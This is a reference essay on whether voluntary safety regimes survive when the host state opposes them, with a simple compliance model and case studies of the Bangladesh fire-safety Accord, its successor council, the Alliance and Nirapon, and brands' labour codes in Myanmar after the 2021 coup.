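# Whether voluntary safety regimes survive when the host state opposes them

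## What a voluntary safety regime needs from the state

A voluntary safety regime is a set of safety or labour rules that private parties, mostly companies, trade unions and non-profit organisations, adopt without legal compulsion and enforce themselves. Joining is voluntary, but a company that has joined may be bound by a contract that a court would uphold, as with the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which clothing brands and unions signed in 2013 after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed. Other regimes cover nuclear power stations, the recycling of paper and plastics and, more recently, the most capable AI models.

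Many of these regimes exist because some government left a gap, but they still depend on government. Their inspectors need visas, their contracts need courts, and the workers who talk to inspectors live under the authority of the local police. The host state is the government with power over the place where the inspections, complaints or restrictions take effect, wherever the companies behind the rules have their headquarters.

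### How private enforcement works

Enforcement starts from a written rule, for example that a factory must keep its fire exits unlocked during working hours. An inspector discovers a breach on a visit, or a worker, union or outside group reports one. The inspector then sends a written finding to the factory and its customers, with a deadline for fixing the problem. If the exit is still locked after the deadline, the customers penalize the factory by cutting their orders or ending them. Nobody in this process can fine or imprison anyone, so the regime's leverage is whatever it can take away from a firm, usually orders, contracts or access to a market.

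The American nuclear industry runs a well-documented version. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the owners of other plants realised that one careless operator could ruin the reputation of them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how INPO inspects plants and gives their operators report cards and recommendations. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but there is money in it too: the industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to INPO members and draws on INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. Trout rates the result an unusually effective case of self-regulation. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article, and favours compulsory insurance for AI developers, so some discount on the praise is reasonable.)

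The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can revoke a plant's licence, backs INPO. Trout describes a case, taken from a history of the industry, in which peer pressure failed and INPO used the state's power instead. INPO leaked damaging information about a plant owner to the commission, which led to the dismissal of the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer.

### What a state can take away

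A private regime depends on the host state for permission, inspection access, legal protection and the safety of complainants. A government can withdraw any one of these and leave the others in place.

Permission means the licences, registrations, visas and court tolerance that a regime needs to operate openly. A non-profit that has lost its registration cannot easily rent an office or pay staff, and a foreign engineer without a visa cannot inspect a boiler. A government can also obstruct a regime without refusing permission outright. If it grants a licence for only three months at a time, the regime will find it hard to hire anyone or to set a repair deadline six months away.

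Inspection access means that outsiders can enter a site or test a system, speak to people freely and take the findings away. An inspector who may walk the factory floor but has to interview workers in front of a policeman learns very little. Access is also incomplete if an outside tester may run every test on an AI model but publish none of the results.

Legal cover protects people and firms from being sued, prosecuted or penalised for taking part. It is the least visible of the four needs, and a regime can lose it even in a country with excellent courts. The usual obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrict output, prices or competition. When several competing buyers agree to drop the same supplier, or several developers agree to hold back the same product, the agreement can look much like a cartel. Trout lists antitrust among the obstacles that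 keep AI developers from policing one another, and argues for compulsory insurance partly because government approval would shield joint work on safety.

A voluntary regime also needs the state to let workers complain without being punished. Inspectors visit a site only a few days a year, often on dates the factory knows in advance, so the regime relies on workers to report what happens the rest of the time. If the police arrest union organisers, or prosecutors treat a report to a foreign body as a crime, the regime's telephone hotline may receive no calls.

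### Absent, indifferent and hostile states

*Governance Without a State?*, a volume edited by the political scientist Thomas Risse, examines places where states are absent, too weak or unwilling to govern. Which of these a voluntary regime faces matters a great deal, and the list should also include states that actively oppose the regime.

An absent state cannot act because it has no working inspectorate, and perhaps no working courts or police. Operating there is difficult, though companies sometimes do more because nobody else will. Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, gives the example of multinational companies in South Africa that paid for HIV/AIDS treatment and education for workers, their families and nearby communities when the public health system did not provide them.

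An indifferent state could intervene in the regime but leaves it alone. It registers offices, issues visas and enforces contracts as it would for any business. Most private regimes assume a state like this, and even then they have gaps. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use under four arrangements, and industry self-regulation came out weakest. Only one mechanism counted as a central lever under self-regulation, compared with seven under national regulation and ten where cloud platforms set the conditions. An industry body can bind only its members, and it has no independent authority to certify their claims. The certification problem is partly a matter of definition, since Ansari's category excludes consortia with accredited auditors, which Ansari says might score better. Such consortia would still be unable to bind non-members.

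A hostile state uses its powers against the regime or the people who use it. Even a government without the capacity to inspect its four thousand factories can do this, for example by cancelling twelve visas.

A state can have respectable reasons for opposing a voluntary regime. Börzel points out that governments have a public mandate and can be held to account for how they use it, while companies and business associations have no such duty. Private provision can also serve insiders at other people's expense, as when a company's security force endangers the community next door. A minister who objects to foreign brands deciding which factories may stay open, or to competitors agreeing among themselves what the public may buy, is making a similar point. But Börzel also warns that state power without the rule of law and democracy tends towards despotism.

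### A condition for compliance

How much obstruction a regime can absorb is partly a matter of arithmetic. The condition below is this reference's own illustration, with invented figures. A firm complies when

**p × q × L > c + S**

Here p is the chance that someone finds the breach, q the chance that buyers or partners then penalize the firm, L the firm's loss if they do, c the cost of fixing the breach, and S the penalty the firm can expect from the state for cooperating. The left side is the expected cost of ignoring the rule, and the right side is the cost of obeying it. Suppose the buyers' orders are worth $2m to the factory (L) and new fire exits cost $0.3m (c).

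| Situation | p | q | S | p × q × L | c + S | Does the firm comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstruction | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | $0.96m | $0.3m | Yes |
| Breaches harder to find | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | $0.32m | $0.3m | Yes, barely |
| Penalties harder to apply | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | $0.60m | $0.3m | Yes |
| Both of these at once | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | $0.20m | $0.3m | No |
| State punishes cooperation | 0.6 | 0.8 | $0.7m | $0.96m | $1.0m | No |

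With these figures, the regime survives either kind of obstruction alone but fails under both, because the probabilities multiply. An immigration office that delays inspectors and a court that makes buyers nervous about cutting off a supplier can together end the regime without either one shutting anything down.

The fall in p can happen without any change to inspections. If inspections alone would catch a breach with probability 0.2 and complaints alone with 0.5, independently of each other, then together they catch it with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6, the figure in the top row. If workers are too frightened to complain, p drops to 0.2 even if every inspection goes ahead on schedule.

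In the last row, inspectors find the breach and buyers are ready to act, but the factory still refuses to comply because complying now costs more than losing the orders. The buyers could make it comply by threatening a loss of about $2.1m, or more than $3m under the double obstruction. But they cannot threaten to withdraw more business than they place, whereas a government that has set S at $0.7m can double it by decree.

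The condition doesn't account for owners who would unlock the exits regardless of the calculation, and few firms know p or q precisely. It also treats compliance as a yes-or-no choice, though a firm can appear to comply without doing so.

Because of that option, survival on paper has to be distinguished from survival in practice. A regime survives on paper if it still exists and has members, and in practice if it still finds breaches and gets them corrected. The factory under double obstruction has no reason to resign, because membership costs little, the certificate reassures customers, and an inspection that finds nothing causes no trouble. The number of members or completed audits can therefore hold steady, or even rise, while the exits stay locked. Better evidence is how many serious breaches the regime finds, how many the firms repair by the deadline, and whether anyone still complains.

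### The shadow of hierarchy

Research on self-regulation has mostly dealt with governments that want firms to do more. Its central claim is that private rules work when the state credibly threatens to step in if they fail, a condition known as the "shadow of hierarchy". *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl's 2008 introduction to a set of European case studies, includes inducements as well as threats, and argues that firms' response to a threat depends on how likely they think legislators are to carry it out.

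Börzel argues that the threat of legislation should help firms both to agree on common rules and to keep them. Agreeing takes time and money, and firms have little reason to accept terms against their interests unless the alternative is worse. Once they have agreed, each gains by leaving the burden to the others, and a business association seldom has sanctions strong enough to prevent that. In this account, the state has to be strong enough for firms to believe the threat, but not so strong that officials see no need for private partners.

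The most useful evidence comes from the paper and PVC industries in Europe. Héritier and Eckert (2008) found in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* that the threat of legislation prompted the firms to regulate themselves. Afterwards, according to Héritier and Lehmkuhl, no public authority strictly monitored either industry's performance or imposed sanctions. The PVC scheme was ineffective. The paper scheme also lacked state control, but strong market incentives made up for it. Two departments of the European Commission had also disagreed over whether to legislate at all, which made the threat less believable.

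Two industries provide only limited evidence, and one of them is a partial exception. Still, the nuclear case supports the same conclusion. Trout cites research arguing that a standing threat of more regulation is crucial to sustaining INPO's regime.

None of these governments was trying to stop the firms. In the condition above, a supportive threat acts as a negative S, because a firm that cooperates avoids a law it would have disliked. A hostile government makes S positive. Credibility should matter here too, since a firm will discount a threatened punishment that one ministry announces and another disowns. A divided government may therefore do a regime less harm than its most outspoken minister threatens.

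### Whether outside pressure can replace the host state

Private rules would have little chance in much of the world if they needed a supportive host state. Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, argue that researchers had overlooked "functional equivalents", other sources of pressure that substitute for the state's threat. Börzel lists several: firms may fear going without a public good they need, a company's home government may bind it wherever it operates, local communities may cause trouble for firms that ignore their standards, and customers may care how firms behave.

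Pressure from customers works under fairly narrow conditions. It is strongest on companies that have a brand name to protect and sell at the upper end of the market in stable democracies where consumers care how goods are made. It is also better at getting companies to reduce the harm their own business does than at getting them to pay for a public service, which is moderately encouraging for factory safety. Börzel's example of Shell shows the limits. Communities in the Niger Delta joined with international human rights and environmental groups to denounce the company's conduct there, and Shell responded by adopting the norms of corporate social responsibility, but whether it follows them in the Delta is still disputed.

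Börzel concedes that all these substitutes depend on a functioning state somewhere, but maintains that a foreign state is enough. Both sides therefore think private rules need a state's backing, and their remaining disagreement is over whether it has to be the host state's.

But the argument for substitutes rests on places where the government is too weak to provide or enforce things, so it doesn't show that outside pressure can overcome a government that resists. Consumers and buyers abroad affect L, and to a large extent q, because they make their purchasing decisions outside the country. The chance of finding a breach depends on people inside the country, including whether inspectors can enter the factory and whether workers dare to speak. A brand willing to drop a dangerous factory still has to learn that it is dangerous. Research comparing audits across countries bears directly on this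 because similar codes and buyers are found under very different governments.

A foreign government can do more than consumers can, because it can fine companies at home for what they tolerate abroad. The fine adds to the expected loss on the left side of the condition, while the host state's penalty stays on the right. A company subject to both may have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

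## Bangladesh: the factory safety Accord and the body that replaced it

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. The next month clothing companies, most of them European, signed the Accord with the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI and eight Bangladeshi union federations. North American companies formed their own body, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The government had little objection at first, having announced that it would accept help from foreign buyers and donors. Five years later it was asking the Supreme Court to let the Accord stay only under conditions that the unions thought would wreck it. In 2020 a new council with factory owners on its board took over the Accord's work in the country.

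### How the Accord worked

A foundation registered in the Netherlands employed the Accord's inspectors. It opened a liaison office in Dhaka in February 2014 with the permission of Bangladesh's investment authority, so the state could also close it. The Accord explained its procedure in the Supreme Court of Bangladesh's *Writ Petition No. 8716 of 2017* (2018), a case a factory had brought against it. Engineers inspected the structure, wiring and fire protection of the factories that supplied the signatories. Each factory and its customers then agreed on a corrective action plan, with deadlines and a way of paying for the work. If a building looked structurally weak, the factory also had to commission a detailed engineering assessment. The engineers returned to check the repairs, and the Accord published the results online. It also supported safety committees inside the factories.

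The brands committed more than $50 million over five years to inspections and support. They also had to negotiate terms with their suppliers that made the repairs affordable, and some brands helped pay for them. Brands and unions each held half the votes on the steering committee, and factory owners had none. If a brand broke its promises, a union could take it to binding arbitration.

If a factory refused to make repairs, its customers first notified it of the breach and then sent a warning letter. If it still refused, every signatory had to stop buying from it and from all other factories under the same owner. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo to the signatories co-written with two other labour groups, calls this termination the programme's most powerful tool. In the compliance condition above, the rule raised L from one customer's orders to those of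 some 200 customers, and also put the owner's other factories at risk.

According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Response to today's High Court hearing on the Bangladesh Accord*, Accord factories had completed 90% of their repairs on average by late 2018, while factories under government inspection had completed 29%. The two groups were not fully comparable, because the Accord's factories had large foreign customers to lose, but the Accord relied on that risk to get repairs made.

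### Factories go to court

The early legal challenges came from private petitioners. Liberty Fashion Wears, which said it had employed 5,000 people and supplied Tesco and Primark, lost its business after engineers working for Tesco reported serious structural weaknesses in one of its buildings in 2013. But engineers from the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), the main factory owners' body, certified the building as safe. A state engineering university said Liberty could use it with caution, and in 2015 a firm appointed by the International Labour Organization rated the factory green. The Accord had accepted Tesco's report without inspecting the building. It scheduled an inspection in April 2014 and cancelled it a day later, and the Accord's brands dropped the factory.

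In *Liberty Fashion Wears Limited Vs. Bangladesh Accord Foundation & ors* (2019), the High Court Division of Bangladesh's Supreme Court, which sits below the Appellate Division, allowed Liberty to bring its petition against the Accord, noting that the company appeared to have no other remedy. The Accord had to inspect the factory, and in March 2017 its engineers put one building and the washing plant in the red category, the most serious. The Accord then refused to supervise repairs, arguing that Liberty was not on its list.

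In February 2018 the High Court ordered the Accord to list Liberty and help it with the repairs. The court held that the Accord had broken its own inspection clause. It also described Tesco's closure of the factory as interference in a sovereign country's internal affairs, and compared the harm to Liberty and its workers with Rana Plaza. That comparison is hard to take seriously, since more than a thousand people died at Rana Plaza. But the procedural complaint was fair, because the Accord had relied on a customer's report to decide the case of a large employer and declined to inspect the building itself. The Accord was probably right about the building, though, because a review panel that the state convened in November 2017 told Liberty to start a detailed assessment within seven days and to limit the load on two floors in the meantime.

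A more dangerous case challenged the Accord's right to continue. The 2013 agreement ran for five years, and brands and unions signed its successor in June 2017. That October the High Court suspended the new agreement until 15 May 2018. Fibre2Fashion's *Bangladesh high court stays new Accord agreement* (2017) names the petitioner as Lima Ferdous, the president of a garment workers' league, so the challenge came, at least formally, from the workers' side. The objection was that the signatories had extended the Accord without the government's approval. Fibre2Fashion reports that factory owners opposed the new agreement and that the government supported them.

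The government did not always oppose the Accord, and in May 2018 it was more lenient than the High Court. In April the court, at the request of Smart Jeans, a Chittagong factory, had barred officials from extending the Accord's stay. The government granted six more months anyway on 10 May. The court responded on 16 May by prolonging its bar for another three months (Mirdha 2018, *Accord's extension runs into trouble*).

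By the autumn the Accord was under an order to cease operating from 30 November, when the government's six months ran out. It appealed, and the court lifted the order until a hearing on 6 December. The government then told the court that the Accord could remain under certain constraints, including that this would be the last extension for its Dhaka office, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Bangladesh Government attempts to paralyze Accord and strip its independence*. An IndustriALL official told the trade magazine Apparel Insider, in *International agencies reject a watered down Bangladesh Accord*, that the Accord could not function if the court imposed them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) records that on 6 December the government asked for time to consider the Accord's response, and that on 10 December it asked for more, which took the case to 17 December.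 The court kept granting short extensions into the spring.

The Accord still had some bargaining power. Its contract bound the brands until 2021, whether or not it had an office in Dhaka. In its response to the hearing, Clean Clothes Campaign acknowledged that an expelled Accord would have to hire foreign engineering firms and could check far fewer repairs. It also cited press reports that the chief inspector would have to declare hundreds of slow factories ineligible to supply any signatory, because nobody could help them finish the work. Expulsion would therefore have hurt many of the owners who wanted it, which is probably one reason both sides settled.

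### The 2019 memorandum

The settlement was a memorandum between the Accord's steering committee and the BGMEA, dated 8 May 2019, which the Appellate Division accepted on 19 May. The memorandum gave the Accord 281 working days, during which brands, unions and factory owners would set up the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC; RMG stands for ready-made garments). The government was not a party to the agreement. The court had made clear that it would grant no more extensions, and the Accord had to negotiate the terms of its departure with the factory owners.

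The owners immediately got a BGMEA unit inside the Accord's Dhaka office. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord achievements secured* describes this as a chief technical officer and an engineer who would learn the work before the handover. The Accord also agreed that one factory's failings would no longer lead to the immediate termination of all its owner's factories. In return, the BGMEA and its knitwear counterpart, the BKMEA, promised to withdraw a customs document called a Utilisation Declaration from any factory that reached the third stage. The document lets a factory import cloth and other materials duty-free, and exporting without it usually costs too much to be worthwhile. The penalty would therefore affect even factories that had found other customers, but the owners' associations would apply it.

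The two sides disagreed almost at once about what they had signed. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Questions raised after agreement reached on Bangladesh Accord* (2019) notes that the memorandum used the word "collaboration" for the BGMEA unit's role in escalation, but a BGMEA press statement suggested that escalation and termination would need the BGMEA's agreement. A press analysis reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2019) gave the same interpretation as the BGMEA and added that a state body would settle disputes between the unit and the Accord. The memorandum also set a date for the handover, replacing a 2017 commitment that the Accord would hand over only to a Bangladeshi body that had passed agreed tests of readiness.

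Union leaders were divided. UNI's general secretary called the agreement an important step forward, and IndustriALL's general secretary welcomed the permanent role it gave to Bangladeshi unions. Maquila Solidarity Network's *Questions raised about agreement on Bangladesh Accord* (2019) reports that Babul Akhter, a Bangladeshi union leader, told Reuters that nobody had discussed the agreement with labour unions and predicted that workers' safety would suffer. The global federations were trying to save an organisation that might otherwise have closed within weeks, while Akhter was judging what would be left of it under the agreement.

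On 1 June 2020 the RSC took over the Accord's office, staff and inspections in Bangladesh, as International Accord's *RSC* confirms. Brands, unions and factory owners each hold a third of the votes on its board, so the unions' share fell from half to a third. The Accord survived as a contract between brands and global unions, later extended to Pakistan under the name International Accord. But in Bangladesh its signatories can fulfil their obligations only through the RSC, which does not answer to the Accord's secretariat.

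### The Alliance and Nirapon

The North American programme, the Alliance, fared worse in court. It closed in December 2018, and a successor called Nirapon took over monitoring its factories. The High Court still ruled on the Alliance's escalation procedure in July 2019, in *M/S BHIS Apparels Limited Vs. Alliance for Bangladesh Workers Safety & ors* (Supreme Court of Bangladesh, 2020). BHIS Apparels supplied both European and American buyers. It had passed an Accord follow-up inspection in May 2017, but the Alliance suspended it in June.

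The court reasoned that the Alliance was performing public functions because it acted with the consent of the state's factory inspectorate and helped the inspectorate with its work. The Alliance therefore had to respect the factory's constitutional rights. The court also reasoned that a body acting for the state could not devise its own penalties without the state's approval, so the whole escalation procedure was void.

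Two details of the case suggest that the state was not uniformly hostile. The state's own factory inspectorate was among those who contested the petition, while the Alliance did not contest it. The inspectorate's side told the court that BHIS had not even begun to reinforce 52 columns, but it lost. The court also observed that the Accord's procedure had lacked official approval until the memorandum with the BGMEA, and it told the Alliance to write a new procedure with "the Government and/or the BGMEA". That wording would allow the BGMEA, a lobby for factory owners, to give the approval in place of the state.

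In October 2019, a factory called Dragon Sweater obtained a six-month High Court ban on Nirapon's activities, which the Appellate Division soon upheld. According to The Financial Express' *SC upholds HC ban on 'Nirapon' activities*, the High Court also asked Nirapon to explain why it should not have to join the RSC, and the factory's lawyer said the petition's purpose was a common platform. The same lawyer had represented Liberty and BHIS, and the same judge sat in all three cases. This may only mean the lawyer had found an argument that worked. But by the end of 2019, any foreign buyers' group inspecting garment factories had reason to think it could avoid a ban only by working through a body where the owners had a vote.

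### The case for the government and the owners

The sovereignty objection to the Accord is stronger than its supporters usually admit. A foundation in the Netherlands could put a Bangladeshi factory out of business by publishing a report on it, and the factory had no say in how the foundation was run. The state already had a labour law and an inspectorate with the power to close buildings. Börzel's point that companies lack a public mandate applies directly, although the unions' half share gave the Accord a better claim than most private regimes to represent the people at risk.

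The owners also had practical complaints. Factories that sold to both continents could face two inspectorates with different standards, as BHIS did. BGMEA (2021) added that no other garment-producing country had an organisation like the Accord, and that owners would not accept "haranguing and bullying by the external forces". Pakistan has since acquired such a programme, but the complaint about other countries was reasonable at the time, because factories in competing countries did not have to pay for the same inspections.

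Owners also object to the cost. BHIS said it had spent 40 million taka on fire hydrants in the fortnight between two letters from the Alliance. Owners have long argued that brands demand such spending while pushing down the price of each garment. The Accord's clause on affordable terms was meant to address this, but owners evidently do not think it did. The president of the BKMEA told The Financial Express in 2025 that buyers' "unethical buying practices" kept manufacturers from getting fair prices. The state compensates the industry to some extent. Prothom Alo's *RMG industry keeps growing despite challenges, but Bangladesh lags behind on wages* puts the industry's corporate tax rate at 12%, the lowest of any business, and the corporate tax concessions to garments and textiles at 58.29 billion taka in 2022–23.

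The weak part of the sovereignty argument in 2018 was the state inspectorate. An official review that Clean Clothes Campaign cited at the time found that it had a third as many inspectors as the Accord, for twice as many factories. The settlement did not put the state in charge. The RSC works within government regulations but is separate from the government, and it describes itself as a permanent monitoring body. Most of the authority that the foreign buyers and unions gave up went to the factory owners, which did little for Bangladeshis who wanted public officials to inspect factories. In their 2025 memo, the campaigners also name public regulation as the long-term goal.

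### Enforcement under the RSC

Clean Clothes Campaign, the Worker Rights Consortium and the Maquila Solidarity Network wrote that memo after research in 2023 and 2024, using the RSC's published records, official import and export data, and other documents. All three have an interest in the outcome. As witness signatories, they helped establish the Accord's credibility, and two of them have observers on its steering committee. They end the memo by asking that owners lose their power over inspections and that workers get at least half the votes. However, most of the memo's figures come from records that others can check, and the groups blame the board but praise the RSC's senior staff.

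The memo reports how many factories the RSC moved to the later stages of escalation:

| Year | Moved to stage 2 (warning) | Moved to stage 3 (termination) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | not given | 24 |
| 2022 | 99 | 17 |
| 2023 | 32 | 12 |
| 2024, to October | 18 | 5 |

These numbers prove little on their own, because some decline in warnings would be expected as factories became safer over ten years of inspections. But the RSC also changed the procedure. A factory at stage 2 can now get an extra grace period for showing "willingness/cooperativeness" or for having completed 90% of its original repairs. The memo's objection is that nearly every factory meets the 90% test, including some whose remaining 10% is a missing fire alarm system. The RSC's own board minutes of March 2023 record that "it is much easier for the factories to get de-escalated now". Leniency is therefore a likely part of the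 explanation, but nobody can say how large a part without knowing how many factories deserved a warning each year.

The evidence on export documents is stronger, because it compares a written deadline with what happened. The BGMEA and BKMEA had four weeks to withdraw a terminated factory's Utilisation Declaration. In the period with complete data they took more than 13 months on average, and up to June 2023 they missed the deadline every time. The memorandum required the Accord's brands to drop all the factories under the same owner if the associations missed the deadline, but the RSC never applied that rule.

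By the memo's count, the RSC had terminated 57 factories by October 2024 (the yearly figures add up to 58). Shipping records show that at least 44 of them were still shipping goods more than 60 days after termination. Their exports after termination came to more than half a billion dollars. The memo gives three possible explanations: the associations never withdrew the documents, they restored them without good reason, or withdrawal does not stop a factory from exporting. The last would be the most embarrassing for the Accord, which gave up a penalty of its own in exchange for the withdrawal of documents.

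At least 13 of the terminated factories kept supplying Accord signatories. The memo records at least 500 such shipments, with Inditex, ASOS and Carrefour among the recipients. Nobody in Dhaka could stop a European retailer from cancelling an order, so part of the failure occurred abroad, where the regime still had a contract and courts to enforce it. If factory owners notice that some brands do not punish dangerous factories as they say they will, q falls even without any action by the host state.

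Neither the RSC nor the BGMEA appears to have answered the memo in public, though the BGMEA did answer an earlier critique by the same campaigners. BGMEA (2020) cited 308 inspections in September 2020 and 344 in October, during the pandemic, and by the following April the BGMEA claimed 1,821 inspections in 904 factories. Those are respectable numbers for the RSC, which was less than a year old, and they are evidence that inspections continued, but they don't show what happened to factories that failed an inspection.

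The official figures are also better than the memo suggests. For 30 September 2026, International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* lists 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, 248 brands (up from 192 in late 2018), and an average repair rate of 81%. The rate was 90% in 2018, but International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh* explains that the method of calculation changed in January 2026, so the two percentages cannot show whether factories have become safer or more dangerous. The average also doesn't show how repairs are distributed. A factory that has fixed all its signs and cables can score well even if it still has no sprinklers.

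### Boilers

Boiler safety offers a clearer test, because the RSC had to build that programme itself. The 2013 Accord did not cover boilers. After a deadly boiler explosion at the Multifabs factory in 2017, the Accord ran a pilot, and in June 2019 its steering committee decided to add boilers to regular inspections from that September. The BGMEA's president, Rubana Huq, replied that "monitored compliance must cease and self-monitoring must begin". Factories refused to cooperate, and the brands did little in response. According to the memo, brands on the steering committee feared antagonising the BGMEA. Concern about that relationship was therefore already slowing inspections a year before the factory owners had any votes.

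The RSC started its boiler programme in December 2020. Four years later it had still not completed the required inspections at 1,211 of the 1,476 factories it covered, even though it had reported in April 2024 that one in six of the boilers it had inspected had an immediate safety problem. In January 2025 a boiler exploded at HDF Apparels in Gazipur and injured at least 30 workers. The factory was in the programme, but the RSC had not reported inspecting the boiler. According to the memo, an inspection could have prevented the explosion, which is plausible but cannot be verified. By then, pressure from the union members of the board and from the campaigners had led to a decision to hire 27 more engineers.

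### Complaints and the owners' circular

The RSC inherited the Accord's confidential complaints line, and employers have tried to influence it. In a 2024 report that the memo quotes, the RSC said employers' representatives had gone outside the formal process to contact its staff about cases, and had sometimes asked them not to tell the brands about an allegation. Some factories turned away unannounced investigators. In 2023, RSC interviewees told the Centre for Policy Dialogue, a think tank in Dhaka, that indirect pressure from employers and government agencies prevented staff from resolving complaints as actively as before. The Centre also reported a claim that workers were losing interest in complaining.

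The complaint totals do not support that last claim. BGMEA's 2020 reply said that the Accord and RSC had handled 733 complaints up to then, while International Accord's *Statement* (2025) says that workers had filed more than 4,000 by November 2025. These figures measure different things, complaints handled and complaints filed, and neither shows how many ended well. But most of the growth came after the handover, when workers should have been calling less if they were frightened.

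Many of those callers had problems the line did not cover, such as unpaid wages. On 20 October 2025 the RSC's board decided to accept such complaints, along with cases about child labour, discrimination and the freedom to join a union. The first phase would start on 16 November with 58 brands and 1,185 factories, and the rest would follow in May 2026. Brands and unions supported the plan, but the owners' representatives opposed it.

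On 9 November, the day the Accord announced the expansion, the BGMEA sent its members a circular asking them not to respond to any RSC letter about the new complaints. The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025) quotes Mohammad Hatem, who was both BKMEA president and an RSC board member, as saying that such matters were outside the RSC's jurisdiction and that the industry could not bear the extra cost. By 4 February 2026 the expansion was on hold. The Accord's notice now describes a phased plan that will begin with selected factories and brands, but gives no date.

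When brands and unions agree, they have two-thirds of the votes on the RSC's board, so the owners cannot block a decision there, but they can tell four thousand factories to ignore it. Sheikh Hasina, whose government had fought the Accord, had lost power in 2024, before the circular went out, and there is no sign that her successors ordered it. The owners no longer needed a ministry's help to hold up a programme they disliked. According to the memo, owners chosen under the BGMEA's previous leadership, which also fell in 2024, still held their seats on the RSC's board in February 2025.

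### Police and the unions

A worker who reports a blocked exit may also be a union member who goes on strike, and the state has often treated strikers harshly. After protests over the minimum wage in the winter of 2018–19, the Worker Rights Consortium published *Banning Hope*, a report on mass firings, violence and what it called false arrests. BGMEA (2019) welcomed the scrutiny but objected that the report generalised from five cases. In December 2019, BGMEA (2019) counted 27 legal cases connected with the protests, of which 10 had been withdrawn and 17 were being withdrawn. Around the same time, headlines collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that hundreds of workers still faced charges.

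At least one brand, Primark, used its buying power in this dispute, suspending orders from some factories while it investigated the dismissals. Such pressure might work where the factory filed the case, because the factory can drop it. It may explain some of the ten withdrawals, although the BGMEA did not credit any buyer with them. Where the police brought the charges, suspending orders punishes a factory that has no power to release anyone.

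The change of government in 2024 did not end the confrontations. IANS's *Concerns raised over unpaid wages, mass layoffs, unsafe working conditions* (2026) cites a report by the human rights group Justice Makers Bangladesh in France, which described prosecutions and the use of batons, tear gas and rubber bullets against largely peaceful garment protests in the first half of 2026. Larger protests over the minimum wage followed in late October. On 1 November police detained nineteen people in Dhaka. Hindustan Times' *Police vehicle torched, factories shut* reports that protesters had burned a police vehicle and attacked officers, which any government would treat as crimes. Ajker Patrika's *Wages Up, Questions Remain* cites reports of two deaths during the movement.

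The same government set up a wage board that day and let the unions nominate members. One nominee was Babul Akhter, who had complained in 2019 that the Accord's future was settled without the unions. On 25 November the board raised the monthly minimum wage from 12,500 taka to 17,000, a little over half of the 30,000 the protesters wanted. The next day police used tear gas and sound grenades on workers trying to block a highway.

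## Myanmar: private labour codes after unions were outlawed

Unions in Bangladesh remained legal and kept their seats on the RSC's board, although police arrested trade unionists. In Myanmar the military overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021, outlawed labour organisations and pursued their leaders. It still let foreign clothing brands place orders, set rules for their suppliers and send inspectors. The brands therefore kept most of their leverage to enforce those rules but lost many of the people who used to report breaches.

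### What the rules needed from unions

The brands that bought from Myanmar had codes of conduct, which typically ban forced labour and protect the right to join a union. A widely used model is the Base Code of the Ethical Trading Initiative (ETI), a British alliance of companies, unions and charities. Brands checked their suppliers mainly through social audits, private inspections that the buyer or the supplier usually pays for. Unions could report what the auditors missed, such as workers having to clock out and then keep working, and they gave workers some protection against being sacked for speaking up.

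Action, Collaboration, Transformation (ACT) needed unions even more. The Irrawaddy's *Global Clothing Factory Deal Ditched in Protest at Myanmar Junta* (2021) describes it as an agreement between IndustriALL and 20 brands, including H&M, Primark and Zara's owner Inditex, to pursue living wages. A factory that raises wages alone risks losing orders to a cheaper competitor, so ACT planned for unions and employers to negotiate wages across the industry, while the brands changed how they bought clothes so that factories could afford the higher wages. Myanmar had been a priority country for ACT since 2018, according to Asia Garment Hub's *ACT ceases engagement in Myanmar* (2021).

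Less than three weeks after the coup, ACT (2021) expressed deep concern in a joint statement and repeated the brands' commitment to labour rights. By December it had stopped operating in Myanmar. Glover (2021), in *ACT puts a halt to operations in Myanmar*, explains that IndustriALL's local affiliate, the IWFM, had withdrawn because of the difficulties unions faced in acting for workers. The loss of the union partner is enough to explain ACT's decision, though The Irrawaddy's headline presents it as a protest. Wage bargaining cannot continue without someone to sign for the workers, and brands cannot hire a replacement for that role as they can for an auditor.

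ACT's departure did not oblige its members to stop buying. H&M, Inditex and Primark all still had suppliers in Myanmar in early 2023.

### Following a complaint

Before the coup, a worker with a grievance could go to the factory's union, if it had one. The union could raise the matter with the manager and then with the brand. IndustriALL's *Human rights due diligence is not possible in Myanmar* reports that after the coup the military outlawed unions and left workers with no mechanism to help them. In March 2021 the military also imposed martial law on Hlaing Tharyar and Shwe Pyi Thar, two industrial townships of Yangon, allowing military tribunals to try civilians there.

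In Images magazine's *Myanmar*, a union leader called Khaing recalls that many union leaders were arrested and others hounded at their factories and homes. Factories announced that their collective agreements no longer applied. Khaing says no system remains for workers who suffer physical or sexual abuse.

In October 2022, workers at the Pou Chen shoe factory in Shwe Pyi Thar, an adidas supplier, walked out for three days to demand that daily pay rise from 4,800 kyat to 8,000. Management refused and dismissed 26 of them for violating their contracts. Although unions were outlawed, the dismissed workers could still petition the labour ministry and ask adidas to investigate, and India Today's *Sacked Myanmar workers urge global shoe-making company to investigate labour conditions* reports that they did both. Management paid them cash but would not take them back.

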